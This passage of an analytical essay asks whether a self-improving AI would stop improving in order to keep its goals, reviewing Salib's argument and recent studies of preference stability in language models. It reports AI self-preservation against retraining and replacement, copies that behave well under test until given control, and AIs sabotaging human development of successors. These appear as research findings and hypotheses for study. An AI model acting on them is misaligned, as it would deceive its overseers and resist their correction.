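value of n upgrades = n − n³/4,800

The first twenty upgrades reduce the value of her friendships by less than 2, but the first sixty reduce it by 45. Her net gain is highest at forty upgrades, at about 27, and by seventy she is worse off than if she had never started.

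A person who minded the damage twice as much would stop at 28 upgrades, and one who minded it half as much would stop at 57. The cutoff changes by a smaller factor than the person's concern because the damage rises so fast. Doubling the importance of the damage would halve the best number of upgrades if the damage rose with the square of n, but would reduce it by only about 7 per cent if the damage rose with the eleventh power. So if the damage does rise very steeply, people who care about their friends to quite different degrees should stop at similar points.

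That would be a fairly precise limit, but it needn't be near the top of the human range. With the cubic cost, Ana should stop at twenty only if she minded the damage four times as much as she does. The cost might also stay low for longer and then rise suddenly, perhaps when the pace of her friends' conversation began to bore her. Where that happens depends on who her friends are, whether they take upgrades too, and what they like to do together. The edge of present human ability would be the right place to stop only if friendships began to fail at about that point, and neither Job nor the pod people are evidence that they do.

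## Whether a self-improving AI would stop for the same reason

Suppose a program's final goal is to make paperclips, and it can build a more capable version of itself. If the new version has the same goal, it will make more paperclips. If it has a different goal, it may use the steel for something else, and the more capable it is, the less the old program can do about it. So if a program can't carry its final goals into a more capable version, those goals give it a reason not to build that version. A person has a similar reason to refuse an upgrade that would make them stop caring about their friends.

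Many writers have expected an AI to improve itself while keeping its goals. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares an AI's reason to keep its goals with a person's reason to refuse a brain implant that would raise her IQ but make her want to kill her loved ones. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book on AI risk, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. The law professor Peter Salib considers an AI that can't improve itself and also keep its goals.

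### Salib's argument

Salib first posted the paper in May 2023. Gans had already reached a similar conclusion with an economic model, but only by assuming that the sole way an AI could improve itself was to build narrower programs that specialise in gaining power. Gans also assumed that the AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving a powerful AI the goals its maker intends. Salib tries to avoid both assumptions.

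One difficulty with an AI copying its goal into its successor is that the goal may refer to the AI itself. If a program's goal covers only the paperclips that it makes, its copy's goal will cover only those that the copy makes, and the two will compete for steel.

A second difficulty is that an AI may not have learned the goal its programmers wrote down. They train it with an objective function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and it may learn to pursue something that only correlated with a high score. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys, so every key the AI picked up let it open another chest. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key, although half were useless.

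A paperclip program might similarly come to want to bend wire for its own sake because bending wire earned it rewards. If it trains a successor with the same reward formula, the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to want casting. The successor would score better by the formula, but it would use up the metal that the first program wants to bend. To prevent this, the first program would have to find its own learned goal among billions of numbers and install it in the successor. When Salib wrote, nobody knew how to read such goals.

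An AI will hold back only if it notices this risk before it improves itself. Salib thinks it probably will, because to notice the risk it needs to know only that it has goals and that a successor might have others. To improve itself, it also needs expertise in advanced machine learning, and to do so safely it has to find the rare improvements that preserve its goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

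These steps may not happen in this order, since an AI might improve itself by trial and error without understanding its own goals. Salib allows for this case and expects such an AI to stop once it notices the risk. But by then its goals may have changed, and it would protect the new ones.

AIs may also have little control over whether self-improvement continues. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) reports that AI companies are starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, and it did so from that single request. When asked for improvements, it tried many. This suggests that an AI may do the work simply because someone asks, but it is weak evidence against Salib because the new model was far less capable than the AI that trained it and posed no threat to it.

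### Copies, tests and back-ups

Some improvements carry little risk to an AI's goals. The forum user truepath raised Salib's puzzle independently, and a reply suggested that an AI could expand its own abilities, for example by running on faster processors, much more safely than it could create a new kind of mind. Salib agrees that running faster is relatively safe, but adds that even speed might alter priorities. A human mind running very fast would find the physical world painfully slow and might lose interest in it.

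Unlike Ana, an AI can also copy its code, inspect the copy and restore an earlier version, as Suber suggested. Ana had to refuse the operation that would triple her ability with a 30 per cent chance of preserving her preferences, because it was worth only 0.9 to her. An AI could make the same change to a copy and test it. Suppose the test passes every copy that has kept the goal and one in ten of the others. Out of 100 copies, the 30 that kept the goal would pass, along with 7 of the 70 that didn't. A copy that passes therefore has an 81 per cent chance of sharing the goal, and is worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43.

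The test is less useful if the copy is clever enough to recognise it. A copy with a different goal has a reason to behave well until the original hands over control. If every bad copy passes, the original learns nothing from the test and the change is again worth 0.9. The original could inspect the copy's code instead, but if the goal is learned, it would need to be able to read learned goals, which Salib thinks it cannot do.

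Back-ups have a limitation that also applied to Ana. Asked about them on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib (posting as petersalib) replied that a successor with new goals wouldn't want to go back. This is a good answer if the AI overwrites itself. If the original stays in charge and only experiments on copies, it doesn't need their consent, but it does need to keep control of something more capable than itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) finds no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. So copying gives an AI more chances to check the result, but the AI still has to know what to check for.

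An AI may also not care who achieves its goals. If it only wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, it loses nothing when a successor with the same goal replaces it. Salib accepts that such an AI might welcome its replacement. Ana couldn't welcome hers, because she wants to be with her friends herself. Salib expects most AIs to have goals that refer to the AI itself, since training rewards an AI for its own actions. But an AI rewarded for making paperclips could learn to want paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, so its training doesn't settle which kind of goal it has.

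### Competition with other AIs

An AI that would prefer to stop may still go on if it expects a rival to improve. Suppose two programs with different goals each value a future in which neither improves at 6. Each could build a successor that partly shares its goal, which would be worth 3 to it whatever the other does. If one holds back and the other improves, the one that held back gets only 1. Let q be the chance that the rival improves. Holding back is then worth

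6 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 6 − 5q

so a program should build the successor if q is above 0.6. It would do so knowing that its goals would suffer, because it expects them to suffer more if it waits.

At an event in October 2026, Conitzer heard some people describe the choice facing companies and countries as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Others there disagreed. The two programs are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Salib suggests that AI development may also be a stag hunt, and that stag hunts may be somewhat easier to resolve.

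Salib also thinks AIs could build trust more easily than humans. They might show each other their code, or predict an identical rival by considering what they would do themselves, and there may be very few of them at first. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests that AIs may be able to coordinate where humans have failed. But showing code helps only if the other side can understand it, and the learned goals that make a successor risky are the hardest part to read.

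An agreement among AIs wouldn't stop humans from building better ones. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage that work, partly because people tend to switch off old models when new ones arrive. But if an AI can't prevent its replacement, its present goals may be lost anyway, and a successor that shares some of them is better than one that shares none.

### When small errors grow

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents covers only those that choose perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) find that what happens when an agent is slightly imperfect depends on the kind of imperfection.

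Take an agent that chooses imperfectly, so that each decision may fall short of the best one by up to ε. Up to a constant factor, the most it can have lost by step t, compared with the best it could still achieve from there, is

ε / γ^(t−1)

where γ is the discount factor. The loss can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows like this:

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
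|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 51 | 1.94 |
| 67 | 10 |

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, it counts a loss fifty steps away at only about half a per cent of its size. A modification that leads to a loss of 1.94 by then looks like a loss of 0.01 now, and an agent that overlooks differences of 0.01 may go ahead. An equally careless agent that can't modify itself avoids this growing loss, because its later decisions are as good as its first. A more patient agent, with a γ of 0.99, also risks less, with a possible loss at step 51 of only about 0.017.

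An agent with limited knowledge does better. Suppose it chooses perfectly and has a discount factor of 0.9, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step. It loses at most about 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. The error doesn't grow because the agent keeps acting on the same slightly wrong goal and never adopts a change that looks worse by that goal. Tětek and colleagues prove similar results for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or a slightly wrong discount factor. If an agent also chooses imperfectly, though, its losses can again grow exponentially.

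These results describe worst cases rather than predictions. Tětek and colleagues use the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which the agent has unlimited power to modify itself. They also assume that no human corrects the agent and that every error stays below a fixed size. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the goal-preservation results as conditional results about idealised agents. It regards it as an open question whether real systems based on language models would keep their goals over a long series of updates.

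In this result, an imperfect agent sees almost nothing wrong with the change that ruins it. If it knows that it makes small mistakes, it may still have reason to limit how often it modifies itself, even when each modification looks harmless. This reason for caution is absent from Salib's argument, in which the AI refuses a successor because it sees that its goals may not survive.

### A cap on capacity

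*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) derives a different limit. An agent that learns from examples picks a rule from a family of possible rules. If the family's capacity, or richness, is too great for the number of examples, many rules will fit the examples perfectly and still be wrong about new cases. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way.

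For example, suppose an agent uses the sign of a polynomial to label points on a line plus or minus. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can label two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus. Its VC dimension is therefore 2, and for degree d the VC dimension is d + 1. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit will eventually be able to match any set of examples, including random ones, and a good fit will then be no evidence that it will label the next point correctly.

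Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps its guarantee of being able to learn if and only if the capacity of all the families it could reach, taken together, is limited. They propose that it accept a modification only if this improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on how many examples the agent has. They assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, and they mostly treat one kind of modification at a time. The guarantee must hold for every possible source of examples, so an agent that exceeds the cap may still learn well from the data it actually receives.

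This limit concerns learning, not the stability of preferences. An agent could exceed the cap without its goal changing, or come to want something else while staying below the cap. For Ana, exceeding it would be like becoming so ingenious that she could invent a theory to fit any set of experiments on cells, and so could no longer tell which theories were true. She would have a reason to stop even if she still loved her friends just as much.

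The two problems overlap when an AI has to learn what to value. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if an agent can increase its capacity without limit, a finite number of human corrections may no longer generalise to new cases. The agent could obey every correction it had received and still misjudge what people wanted next.

### Measurements in language models

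Researchers have begun to test whether language models have stable preferences. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024), an early study of models that are now well out of date, looked for two traits that might together undermine a model's goals. These were a readiness to reconsider a plan whenever doing so would change what to do next, and a tendency to change preferences when examining them.

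In a test of the first trait, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were given quadratic equations and told to start by factoring, a method chosen to fail. They were interrupted at intervals and asked whether to switch methods. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to recommend switching just before it switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo didn't. A separate test, in which four models had to find the best of three gambling machines, showed no clear trend with ability.

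For the second trait, Lucassen and colleagues used the card game Dominion. They drew 50 random sets of six cards and asked each model which card it preferred in every pair. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A had a preference cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When asked about the cycles it had, GPT-4 chose to remove them every time, however the researchers phrased the question.

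Lucassen and colleagues conclude that preference instability may be rising as models become more capable. The result could equally mean that GPT-4 was closer to having stable preferences, since fewer of its preferences needed revising, even though it was more willing to revise them. The preferences were also instrumental, because a player wants a card in order to win. Making them more consistent doesn't change any final goal.

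*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much language models liked or disliked futures in which their preferences had reversed to different degrees. Larger models were less willing to accept substantial changes. That is what one would expect if more capable models cared more about keeping their values, but the researchers caution that it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

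The effect of training seems to depend on the stage. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models' stances on topics such as abortion through supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate sample answers, and then preference optimisation, where it learns from comparisons of better and worse answers. The stances that models acquired during supervised fine-tuning hardly changed during preference optimisation, with any of three common methods. This held for popular training data, and other data might have moved the stances more.

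The experiment most relevant to Salib's argument is in Hao and Ho's *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026). They trained five models to identify with one of five things: their weights (the numbers that training sets), the running program, the model family, their goal or their preferences. The training texts described what the model was and what would end it, but not what it should want or do. The researchers then asked the models whether they would approve various changes.

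Models trained to identify with their preferences rejected a replacement of those preferences 24 percentage points more often than untrained models did. Models trained to identify with their goal rejected a new goal only 8 points more often. Training often made the models more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with, and it didn't make them resist change in general.

Hao and Ho also proposed shutting a model down and giving its work to an identical one. Untrained models approved 47 per cent of the time, while models that identified with their goal approved 95 per cent of the time. This fits the point that an agent may accept replacement if it cares only that someone pursues its goal. When given control over a successor, the trained models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. However, all these choices were hypothetical and had no consequences for the models.

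Stroganov's experiment, in which models rewrote their own instructions, comes closer to self-improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after one to three rounds. It said that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest"; it did not stop to protect its values. Grok-4 tended to stop when it could choose its own aim or was asked to make itself happier, but not when it was asked to make itself better. The models' stated values lasted, though their wording kept changing.

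### Whether stated preferences are final ones

A model's answer may not express a preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. If a model changes its choice when the options swap places, or when their labels change from a and b to x and y, it is responding to how the question is written. New labels barely affected most models in the clearest cases, but several became less consistent in harder ones. Some models' answers also shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the researchers described the situation differently.

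Even a consistent answer may not reveal a final preference. A model might oppose a change to its values because it has learned that AIs in stories do so, or because its training described its values as part of what it is. It might also have a purely instrumental reason, as Ravi did when he wanted to know why cells age. And a model can list honesty among its values in every version of its instructions and still behave dishonestly. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) examines drift in what an agent actually prioritises, such as a research agent starting to prefer publishable findings to replication, and a stable list of values could conceal that drift.

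The beetle pill suggests a better test. Researchers could give a model a goal that others were certain to achieve, offer it a useful upgrade that would replace that goal, and see whether it still refused. The choice would need real consequences, and the result would need to hold when the researchers reworded the offer. If the model accepted, it probably valued the goal's stability only as a means. If it refused, it might value stability for its own sake, or it might want to achieve the goal itself, as Ana wants to be the one who plays on Thursdays.
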